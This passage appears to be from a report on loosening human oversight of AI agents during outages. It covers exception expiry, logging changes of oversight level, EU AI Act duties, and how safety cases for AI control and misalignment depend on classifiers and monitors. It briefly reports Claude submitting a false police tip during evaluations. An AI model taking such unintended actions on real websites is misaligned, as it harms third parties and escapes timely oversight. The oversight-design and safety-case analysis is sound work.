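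Suppose the shop made 40 exceptions last year. In 34 of them, the engineer let the agent restart a payment server that had run out of memory. The other six have nothing in common except that people were busy, and one involved the customer database. The head of operations can have a reviewer examine the 34 restarts without time pressure and judge whether each was right. If they were, the shop should write a narrow rule that allows such restarts. Nobody would sign a rule that lets the agent change the customer database whenever people are busy, so the database exception should not become a rule.

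Waymo's permanent change after the San Francisco blackout was similarly narrow. An exception should become permanent because someone decided to keep it and can explain why, not because nobody changed the setting back.

### Ways to end an exception

*Automatic expiry* is the simplest remedy because nobody has to remember to end the exception. In Norway, the general exception lasted from one hour at Oslo University Hospital to 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. But Riksrevisjonen found that when one person used it at the North Norway hospital, the record also opened to other staff for the full 24 hours. A time limit doesn't prevent that wider access, and it won't stop an exception from becoming routine if the same person can start it again with a few clicks.

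A *reset at the end of the incident* matches the purpose of the exception more closely than a time limit does. If the shop fixes the outage in 40 minutes, a two-hour exception leaves the agent loosely supervised for another 80 minutes, which a reset avoids. But a reset depends on somebody declaring the incident over, and people often leave an incident open for days while they look for the cause. The shop can use both, so that approvals return when somebody closes the incident or the time limit expires, whichever comes first.

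*Renewal by someone else* would have helped at NASA, where the same manager imposed the launch constraint and waived it. A second person has less invested in the earlier decision and may ask why the exception is still necessary. This fails if the second person always agrees. Scrutiny can also deter people from legitimate use. In a Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 5.1 percent of respondents had at least once skipped information they should have read, because the log could trace the access to them.

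A *limit on uses* makes the organisation review the rule itself. After the fifth outage in which engineers drop the same approvals, for example, the head of operations would have to revise the rule or explain why it should stay. Five uneventful uses show that the rule often gets in the way, but they are almost no evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a harm rate of 45 percent. The limit should trigger a review without blocking the sixth use, because engineers may need it at 3 a.m.

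Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, offers a format that combines several of these remedies. It is a table with one row for each task in which an AI agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, and every row has an expiry date. Lenny Zeltser designed it for security teams but suggests the same columns for other work. The shop's row might look like this:

| Column | Entry for payment-service repairs |
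|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent reads logs alone at any time, restarts payment servers alone during a declared outage, and asks before any other change |
| Accountable person | Head of operations |
| Gate | The engineer on duty approves other changes and can stop the agent |
| Residual risk | A restart may interrupt payments, so the agent restarts one server at a time |
| Reevaluation trigger | A restart that makes an outage worse, a new model, or the fifth use; the row expires on 31 March |

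The last column matters most here. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails and might lose some autonomy if it removed two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change to the model also reopens the decision about autonomy, because the agent earned it with the previous model. For the shop, 75 uneventful outages with one model wouldn't automatically justify the same autonomy for its successor.

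The row's expiry date limits how long the standing permission lasts, but the looser setting should still end with each outage. Zeltser also points out that each row has to be enforced, through the tool's settings or a manual check. If the row expires on 31 March and nobody changes the agent's settings, the agent will keep restarting servers on its own in April. A manager who has to renew 40 rows in one afternoon may approve them as automatically as a tired engineer approves commands.

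### When the time runs out during the outage

A preset expiry time may arrive before the service is back. How much this matters depends on what expires. If only the looser oversight level ends, the agent needs approval for each change again. With six changes left and two minutes per approval, the outage lasts 12 minutes longer and costs the shop another $12,000, which is tolerable.

The expiry of a temporary oversight level causes more problems if the agent's permissions end at the same moment. Suppose an agent with temporary access to two databases is halfway through moving payment records between them. When the access expires, the agent can neither finish the job nor undo it. The shop should therefore let the oversight level expire first and withdraw access only once the agent has reached a safe stopping point.

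The system could warn the engineer ten minutes before the exception expires. The engineer could extend it once, for perhaps 30 minutes, but any further extension would need a second person. If nobody responds to the warning, the system would again require approvals. Where people could die because of a delay, those at the scene should be able to renew the exception themselves and explain it afterwards. A clinician using Patients Know Best can renew an exception by logging in and repeating the steps.

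The shop can use its past outages to help choose the time limit. If 18 of the last 20 ended within two hours, a two-hour limit would have run out during the other two. During those longer outages, conditions have probably changed the most since someone approved the exception, so pausing to reconsider it may be worth a few minutes of lost sales.

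## What must be recorded when oversight changes

Suppose the engineer drops some approvals during the outage, restores them afterwards and goes to bed. On Monday, several customers complain that the shop charged them twice. Whoever investigates has to be able to answer these questions:

- Which oversight level applied at each moment?
- Who changed it?
- On what authority did they change it, and what reason did they give at the time?
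- What did the agent do under the looser level?
- When did the earlier level return?

Agents normally keep a log of their actions, such as this one:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 03:21 | Read memory use on the payment servers |
| 03:23 | Restart payment server 2 |
| 03:24 | Restart payment server 3 |
| 03:26 | Return the payment software to the previous version |

The last command caused the double charges. The engineer may have approved it without knowing about that risk. Approvals may have been off, so nobody read the command. Or a colleague may have switched them off while the engineer still expected the agent to ask. The log looks the same in all three cases, but the shop should respond differently to each. The logged times don't show which case occurred, because an engineer can approve a command in ten seconds and an unsupervised agent can spend two minutes on one.

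*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a similar argument about work that people and AI systems share. Ordinary logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. The paper proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each time a person exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and a legal case about an Air Canada chatbot, so how well people would keep such records in an emergency remains untested.

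It can be hard to tell who changed the oversight level. In Claude Code, the change may come from the user, an administrator, Anthropic or the program itself. Users can also change the mode while answering a different question. According to Anthropic, if they started the session with bypass enabled, one of the options for accepting a plan also switches it to bypass mode. A useful record therefore includes both how the change happened and whose account it came from.

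### A sample record

Suppose the head of operations has signed a standing permission that lets the agent restart payment servers alone during a declared outage. The engineer on call uses it at 3:22 a.m. A complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and incident | Change 17, part of the payment outage declared at 03:04 UTC |
| Agent | Repair agent, with the exact versions of its model and program |
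| Level before | Manual: the agent asks before every change |
| Level after | The agent restarts payment servers 1 to 3 without asking, one at a time, and asks before any other change |
| Permissions | Can read logs, restart the three servers and deploy payment software; cannot reach the customer database |
| Start | 03:22:10 UTC, after action 40 |
| Changed by | The engineer on call, through a personal login, in the settings menu |
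| Authority | Standing permission for payment repairs, signed by the head of operations, valid until 31 March |
| Reason | "Servers 2 and 3 keep running out of memory. Each needs a restart about every ten minutes until we find the leak." |
| Alternatives | "Tried the backup payment processor at 03:15. It rejected our login." |
| Planned end | When the incident closes, or at 05:22, whichever comes first |
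| Notified | Second engineer on call, at 03:22:12; opened the message at 03:24 |
| Actions under this level | 41 to 58: twelve look-ups and six restarts, one of which failed |
| Actual end | 04:05:31 UTC, after action 58; the engineer restored Manual, and the program read the setting back to confirm it |
| Review | Tuesday, by the developer: all restarts justified, no payments lost, backup login repaired |

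The software can fill in most of these fields, so the engineer types only the reason and the alternatives. This might take 30 seconds and, at $1,000 a minute, cost the shop $500 in lost sales. The engineer should write both before the change takes effect, because people who know how an outage ended may remember their reasons differently.

The record describes each oversight level in words because a provider can change what a mode's name means. It lists permissions separately because the mode doesn't determine them. The entry about the backup processor lets a reviewer check whether the engineer looked for a safer way to save time. It also reveals a fault that the shop can repair before the next outage.

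The program should also attach the current oversight level to every entry in the action log. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a log from an email agent that comes close to this. Before an email goes out, the log lists the rule that the person who started the request must approve the email once the agent has written it. The framework otherwise records permissions and configuration when the agent starts, then the agent's progress through stages such as execution, escalation and completion. If a deployer logged only those stages, the log would not show a switch from Manual to auto halfway through a repair, because the agent is in the execution stage before and after the switch.

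### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and oversight for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and safety components of some regulated products.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
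| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |

Under both articles, the provider or deployer must keep the logs for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with the documentation those rules require.

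The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Loosening oversight at runtime raises the system's autonomy, and a crisis changes the context, so measures that were adequate before may no longer be adequate. *Article 26* adds that overseers must have the training, authority and support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

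None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It left the wording of the four articles unchanged. Where product law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 19 for some products, but not those in Article 26.

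If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the system is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. One unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same model, so a provider could launch a system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Switching between existing modes is probably not a change of design, though adding a looser mode might be.

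The shop's agent would probably fall outside all of these requirements, because repairing a payment service is not on the list of high-risk uses. The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that controls the pressure in a city's water supply could still count as a safety component.

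### Whether a change of level counts as an event

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a system be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. It does not mention changes of oversight level, and a provider could argue that a harmless switch to a looser mode is not relevant to any of these purposes.

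That argument is weak for a system whose instructions require approval of certain actions. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and they can hardly do so without knowing whether the approval requirement was active.

A substantial modification, by the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Because Article 14 is one of the requirements the provider has to meet, a deployer who found an unplanned way to switch off human review could be making a substantial modification, and the system would have to be able to record events that help identify it. If the provider had assessed the looser mode beforehand, selecting it would not be a modification. On this reading, the Act most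 strongly supports logging unplanned changes, which designers are least likely to have built a log entry for.

The case for recording names is weaker. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 12 explicitly requires the log to identify the people who verified a match. It has no such requirement for other systems, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect every log to name the people involved. The duty to keep logs covers only those that the system generates automatically, so it does not cover a chat message in which the engineer explains the change.

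A provider that wants to comply therefore has good reason to log each change of oversight level and when it happened. Recording who made the change, on what authority and why is good practice, but the Act probably doesn't require it. The *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper interprets Article 12 more broadly, but regulators have not adopted that interpretation.

Technical standards may settle some of this. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervision agency listed two as under development (AESIA, 2025): prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. The European Union gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

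In the meantime, AESIA has published a non-binding guide. Its list of typical contents includes the user's identity, the time of each action, the model's version and its configuration parameters. An oversight mode could count as one of those parameters. The guide doesn't list the authority for changing the mode, but its example of an AI system for promoting employees includes the justification for each decision.

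### Catching misuse, reconstructing events and learning from them

The same record can serve readers with very different needs:

| Purpose | When the reader needs it | What it must contain | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching misuse during the crisis | Within a minute or two | Who changed the level, to what, why and until when | Someone outside the repair |
| Reconstructing what happened | Within days | Every action, approval and change of level, in order | Investigators |
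| Learning across incidents | Within months | A few comparable facts about every use, including uneventful ones | Whoever writes the rules |

American nuclear plants report emergency departures from their technical specifications in two stages. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as soon as practical and within one hour, unless it has already reported the event by declaring an emergency. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it must submit a written report within 60 days. The early notice lets the NRC follow the event as it happens, and the later deadline gives the plant time to establish the cause. The plant doesn't need the NRC's permission to depart from the specifications, because a senior operator at the plant can approve the departure.

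An hour would be too long to wait with an AI agent, because an unsupervised agent that makes one change every ten seconds can make 360 before the notice is due. The shop should therefore notify a second engineer automatically as soon as the level changes. The message has to be short, because someone who has just woken up won't read fifteen fields. That engineer also needs the power to restore approvals, so that they can prevent further damage.

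Cars offer a model for reconstructing events. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. After a crash, investigators need to know whether the system or the driver was in control. Each car must therefore have a data storage system that records when the driver activates or deactivates the automation, when the driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating, and when the system signals the driver to take over. Each entry includes the date and a time accurate to within one second.

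The regulation defines an override as driver input that takes priority while the system is still active, so an override doesn't necessarily switch the automation off. An agent's record needs the same distinction, because an engineer who rejects one command in auto mode intervenes without changing the oversight level.

Drivers don't have to record why they took over from an automated system, because investigators can usually see the surrounding traffic and a driver can't type a reason at 130 km/h. For an agent, the reason matters more because the engineer could have waited. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* also requires manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car retains it. Without download instructions, investigators may be unable to open the file.

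According to the UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, these recorders store time-stamped events, such as activation and deactivation, at all times. They also store a continuous series of sensor readings and vehicle movements around a collision or similar trigger. The shop could likewise keep short entries for routine work, and save the full text that the model received around each change of oversight level and each harmful action.

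To learn from exceptions, the shop also needs records of the ones that went well. If it writes a report only when something breaks, it will know how many exceptions caused harm but not how many there were, so it cannot calculate a harm rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when the UN working group on these recorders described its aims in September 2022, its primary objective included evaluating and monitoring overall safety performance. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes later work on a recorder for more general automated driving, which would be used for both safety monitoring and incident investigation.

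Six months of records is too little for this purpose. A shop that makes 40 exceptions a year would have only about 20 on file. Even if all 20 were harmless, the true harm rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Three years of harmless records with the same model would lower that limit to about 2.5 percent. The shop could delete the bulky action logs after six months and keep the one-page records of changes for longer.

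### Why logs fail

The most common weakness of these records is that nobody reads them. In July 2026, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic reported this in October along with other unintended actions on real websites, all during evaluations or internal use. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a more convincing one could have led detectives to an innocent person.

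Nobody had loosened oversight in a crisis in that case, but the delay is still instructive. Anthropic eventually established what the model had done, so it presumably had some record of the action. It lacked a check to alert someone in time. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would also have lost the evidence by the time it looked two months later.

More alerts help only if people read them, so the shop could send them only for changes that affect live systems and record whether anyone opens them. If nobody opens an alert within five minutes, the program could call a third person.

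A record is also unreliable if the agent or the engineer can alter it. An agent that runs on the engineer's computer with the engineer's permissions can usually edit any log file that the engineer can. Even without bad intentions, it might delete old logs when told to free up disk space. The program around the agent should therefore write the record to a separate system where neither the agent nor the engineer can change or delete entries. The engineer can still correct a mistake by adding a new entry.

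A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The program calculates each code from the new entry together with the previous code:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody alters entry 40 of 100, the codes from 40 onwards no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate those 61 codes, so the program should regularly send a copy of the latest code to a system outside that person's control. A hash chain can't reveal events the program never recorded, or show that the reason an engineer originally typed was false.

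If two clocks disagree, the records can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the engineer's laptop, which records changes of mode, is 90 seconds fast. It records that approvals ended at 03:22:10, when they actually ended at 03:20:40. The server, which has the correct time, records a harmful command at 03:21:30. An investigator who trusts both clocks will conclude that the command ran 40 seconds before the change, and that the engineer must have approved it. In fact, it ran without approval 50 seconds after the change. Numbering all events in one sequence avoids this problem, and so does recording the oversight level with each action. A clock accurate to within one second is good enough for recording when a driver takes the wheel, but an agent can run several commands in that time.

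Boilerplate reasons can make a complete record useless, as in the Norwegian hospital log that nobody could audit. Menu options such as "urgent" and "operational need" take one click to select and fit almost any change, so a reviewer can't check them. A good reason includes a claim that a reviewer could find to be false, such as that servers 2 and 3 ran out of memory. The shop could keep a short menu for statistics and also require one sentence naming the failed component.

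### Privacy, cost and blame

The record of a change names an employee and describes what they did at work at three in the morning. The agent's logs may also contain customers' names and payment details. Keeping the record separate from the logs exposes less personal information, because the record can refer to actions by number without copying what the agent read. Most managers then need only the short record, and the shop can restrict the full logs to investigators. Employees also have reason to worry that a manager will use the record to judge who works fastest, so the shop should decide in advance which uses of the record to allow.

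Storing a page of text costs almost nothing, but reading it takes time. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on the record of each of the shop's 40 yearly exceptions, that takes ten hours a year. Reading the full logs would take another 133 hours if each exception covered 200 agent actions and the reviewer spent a minute on each action. The shop has time to read every record of a change but only a sample of the actions, choosing more from outages in which something went wrong.

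A more serious objection is that records may make engineers afraid of blame. An engineer who expects the record to become evidence in a disciplinary hearing may keep approving commands one by one while a hospital's emergency line is down. The Norwegian hospital survey found some reluctance of this kind. Others may loosen oversight without recording it, for example by logging in with a colleague's account, which leaves the organisation with a false record.

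Regulators differ on how much explanation to demand. Under 14 CFR 91.3, an American pilot who breaks a flight rule in an emergency must send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one. The nuclear rule always requires notification. The pilot's rule puts less pressure on people who must act in seconds, but the regulator may never learn of violations that caused no harm. For AI agents, software can record a change in oversight without any effort from the engineer, so the main choice is when to ask for the reason.

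At the shop, asking for a one-sentence reason before the change costs a few hundred dollars and may prevent a careless change. Where someone could die during that delay, the system should make the change at once, automatically record who ordered it and when, and ask for the reason within the hour, even though an explanation given later is less reliable.

The organisation also has to judge the decision by what the engineer knew at the time. The reason and alternatives in the sample record can protect an engineer who made a sensible choice that ended badly. But few people will believe a promise of fair treatment if the first engineer to write an honest record loses their job over it.

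A record that covers only loosening also makes caution seem to have no downside. An engineer has to explain dropping the approvals but may never have to explain keeping them through two hours of needless outage. The shop can correct this by recording refused requests to loosen oversight, and by asking in each review whether the approvals that stayed on were worth the delay.

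## Whether loosening under pressure undermines a safety case

Before installing the repair agent, the shop presumably had reasons to think it was safe enough to use. If somebody set those reasons out as an argument with evidence, the shop has a safety case. It probably depends on a particular oversight level, so if the engineer loosens that level during an outage, the shop needs to know how much of the argument still holds.

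### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, and the main claim is that the system meets them. The scope covers the system's design and safeguards, along with assumptions about how people will use it. A very short case for the repair agent might look like this:

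| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent takes fewer than one harmful action a week, on average |
| Argument | It seldom attempts anything dangerous, and the classifier blocks most of what it does attempt |
| Evidence | In trials, it made one dangerous attempt per 10,000 actions, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands |
| Assumptions | The shop keeps the same model, the agent takes about 2,000 actions a day, and it runs in auto mode |

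The 89 percent figure comes from Anthropic's experiment with clearly dangerous commands, and the other figures are invented. The oversight level appears only in the last row, but the argument depends on it, because the classifier blocks nothing when switched off.

Readers of a safety case should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The case's claim must also be about an outcome. Buhl and colleagues would not accept "We followed the industry's testing standard", because a company can follow a standard and still have a dangerous product.

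Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with such standards. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies used to demonstrate that a plant was safe by showing that it complied with design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. One of those accidents, the 1988 explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators now often must approve one before granting a licence.

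There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics think they can give a false sense of assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

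- *Inability*: the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- *Control*: the measures around the model would prevent one.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause one, but reliably would not.
- *Deference*: AI advisers that people have good reason to believe judge the model to be safe.

Loosening oversight directly weakens a control argument, because oversight is one of the control measures, but it hardly affects an inability argument. The effect on a trustworthiness argument depends on why the model behaved well in tests. If it behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, the results are weak evidence of how it would act when nobody is checking. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this concern about Anthropic's evidence for Claude Opus 4.6.

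Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability argument for a model available to anyone with a free account. The system it describes still includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. The argument covers only a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and extra training that uses up to 10 percent of the original computing power. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

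*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the influence of both papers on the International AI Safety Report and on the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also argues that safety cases for AI alignment differ considerably from established practice in the industries where the term originated.

Anthropic published an early example in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. One is that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated.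 The safeguards it describes include classifiers that block actions, reviews of code changes, and monitoring of actions afterwards.

Anthropic makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, which would help anyone judging the effect of loosening oversight. If Anthropic switched off a blocking classifier during an incident but kept the monitoring, the argument about irreversible threats would probably weaken most, because monitoring afterwards cannot undo the harm.

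The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can clearly verify or falsify. Without such claims, it can be hard to tell which oversight level a company's conclusion about safety depends on.

### The undermining argument

The argument that loosening undermines a safety case has three premises. Here, L stands for whatever level the case assumes:

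1. The case supports the claim that the system is safe enough, on the assumption that it runs at level L.
2. The system now runs at a looser level than L.
3. The company gathered its evidence at level L.

The conclusion is that the case no longer supports the claim for the system as it now runs.

Premise 3 means that the safety case can't be repaired by deleting the assumption about the oversight level and keeping the test results. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for each block and may then choose a safer method. With the classifier off, it would never get that correction, so it may not make the same number of dangerous attempts as it did in the trials.

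The claim has lost its support, but it may still be true. A lift is no more dangerous the day after its inspection certificate expires, but the building's owner can no longer cite the certificate as a reason to use it. Likewise, the agent may well be safe enough without its classifier, but the shop has no argument that it is. If the shop has evidence that the claim is false, such as three harmful actions in one night, it should stop the agent. Otherwise, it can look for other evidence, restrict the agent's permissions or return to level L.

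Losing the safety case also does not settle whether the engineer should loosen oversight, because the shop's claim covers only the harm the agent does, not the harm the outage does. An engineer at a hospital might reasonably accept a level of risk that the safety case does not support for twenty minutes to restore the emergency phone line.

The safety case may not hold after the shop restores auto mode, because the agent may have changed configuration files, created new logins or turned off an alarm while it ran unchecked. Restoring auto mode doesn't undo those changes, so the shop may now have a system that nobody has analysed. Somebody should check what the agent altered before the shop relies on the safety case again.

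An assumption in a safety case can also fail without anyone deciding to loosen oversight. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap it had missed for eleven months, and retrospectively gave a worse rating to one category of chemical and biological risk. A company that lists a safeguard in its safety case therefore needs a routine way to confirm that the safeguard is working.

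### When the workload changes but the level does not

The figures in the shop's case make it possible to calculate what loosening would do. The expected number of harmful actions per week is

7 × actions per day × attempt rate × (1 − catch rate)

At 2,000 actions a day, the agent makes 1.4 dangerous attempts a week, and the classifier lets through 11 percent of them, or about 0.15. The agent is likely to be much busier in a crisis, because it reads more logs, tries more repairs and may run as several copies at once:

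| Actions a day | Dangerous attempts a week | Harmful actions a week with the classifier | Harmful actions a week with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 1.5 | 14 |

If the agent stays at 20,000 actions a day for a week, the shop misses its target of fewer than one harmful action, even if nobody changes the oversight level. The classifier keeps the average below one only up to about 13,000 actions a day. Refusing to loosen oversight may therefore not be enough to preserve the safety case. To meet the target at 20,000 actions a day, the shop would need a check that catches about 93 percent of dangerous attempts.

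Most outages are much shorter than a week, which changes the result. Suppose the agent works at the higher rate for only two hours, with no checks. It takes about 1,700 actions, and the expected number of harmful ones is 0.17. Adding the rest of the week brings the expected number to about 0.32, well within the target. The agent could run unchecked at this pace for about ten hours before the expected number of harmful actions for the week reached one.

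During those hours, however, harmful actions would occur about 90 times as fast as usual. A weekly average would not show this, and a harmful action during an outage may do more harm than one on an ordinary day. The shop could address both problems by adding a second claim to its safety case, that the expected harm per outage stays below a set limit.

These figures assume that the attempt rate and the catch rate stay the same, but a crisis can change either. If the classifier caught only 19 percent of dangerous attempts, as in Ji and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, 1.1 harmful actions a week would get through even at the normal 2,000 actions a day.

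### When oversight did little of the work

The colleague who wants to drop the checks could reply that the agent would be safe at any oversight level. The shop can test this by removing the oversight level from its argument and checking whether the claim still follows. At 2,000 actions a day the claim no longer follows, because 1.4 harmful actions a week is over the target. If the agent took only 1,000 actions a day, it would make 0.7 dangerous attempts a week, so loosening oversight would increase the harm but the claim would still hold.

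The best support for this reply is METR's review of Anthropic's August report, which concerns catastrophes rather than payment records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's claim that the risk was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

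If they are right, an employee who loosened the oversight of an internal agent for an hour last July would have removed little of the real support for the conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Losing a weak safeguard matters less, although the company may have given it more weight in the argument than it deserved.

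METR described its review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

This reply does not help the shop, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe can still charge customers twice. An argument from limited capability has to show that the model cannot cause the harm named in the safety claim. An agent with permission to delete a table of customer records needs no unusual skill to do so.

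For catastrophic risk, the reply also gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different danger, that AI speeds up AI research too much. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As a company becomes less able to rely on its models' limits, its argument has to rest more on oversight, so an hour of loosening would damage that argument more.

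### When another check takes over

A more practical reply is that the shop can replace the check it removes, but the replacement may be too weak. Suppose the classifier keeps blocking harmless repairs, so the engineer switches it off and approves every change by hand. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the engineer did no better, about 1.2 harmful actions a week would get through and the shop would miss its target, even though most people would call the change a tightening because a person now reads each command. The undermining argument therefore applies to any move away from the level the case assumes, including a move to a mode that looks safer.

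An engineer who caught 95 percent would let through 0.07 a week, fewer than the classifier. So the replacement might be better or much worse than the classifier, and during the outage nobody has measured which it is.

The replacement check can be weaker than the original as long as it still supports the claim. At 2,000 actions a day, any check that catches more than about 29 percent of dangerous attempts keeps the average number missed below one a week. At 20,000 a day, the check must catch 93 percent, which human approval cannot achieve, however careful the engineer is. Even if only half of those actions needed approval, reading them at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours a day.

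A comparison of catch rates can also leave out other things the original check did. The engineer may know that undoing last week's release would charge customers twice, which a classifier could not detect without the release notes. The classifier pauses the agent after repeated blocks, and removing the classifier also removes that pause. A replacement may also fail for the same reason as the original. For example, a second classifier on the same provider's servers won't help if a network fault has cut those servers off.

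Safin and Balta advise restricting the agent's permissions. This is often a better substitute than another check because it makes many dangerous actions impossible, not just less likely to succeed. The shop can confirm the restriction in a minute by trying to open the customer database with the agent's login, whereas measuring a new catch rate would take weeks.

### Levels approved in advance

Loosening oversight during an outage does not undermine the safety case if the shop analysed the looser level beforehand, because the case then covers that level. Such a case supports a pre-approved range of oversight levels rather than a single level. The range might allow up to 13,000 actions a day in auto mode, and unchecked restarts of payment servers for up to two hours.

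AI companies have already used ranges for new models. For example, Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope, so it would not have to start again with every release. Medicine, AI research and aviation offer three ways to build a range for changes in how a system operates.

#### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Because this is awkward for software that improves with new data, a manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass before release, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer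 can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

These plans mostly cover software updates over months, not a setting that somebody changes at 3 a.m., but the shop could use the same structure. It would describe the change ("the agent restarts payment servers without asking"), the test ("200 rehearsed restarts under heavy traffic, with no lost payments") and the expected effects. It would run the test beforehand, on a weekday afternoon, so that the engineer could use the looser level immediately when needed.

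A plan like this is useful only for changes that somebody thought of in advance. If a corrupted database causes the outage, permission to restart servers does not help. The engineer also could not add a new change to the plan during the outage, because testing it would take longer than the repair.

Testing each change separately can also miss what happens when several occur together. Suppose that the workload triples, that the attempt rate triples, and that the catch rate falls from 89 to 70 percent:

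| What changes | Harmful actions a week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Workload only | 0.46 |
| Attempt rate only | 0.46 |
| Catch rate only | 0.42 |
| All three | 3.8 |

Each change alone leaves the shop well within its target, but together they exceed it almost fourfold. A crisis is likely to cause them all at once, because the same fault makes the agent busier, its surroundings stranger and its mistakes harder to recognise. The shop should therefore set its range for combinations of conditions, even though this narrows it.

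#### Safety cases that track live data

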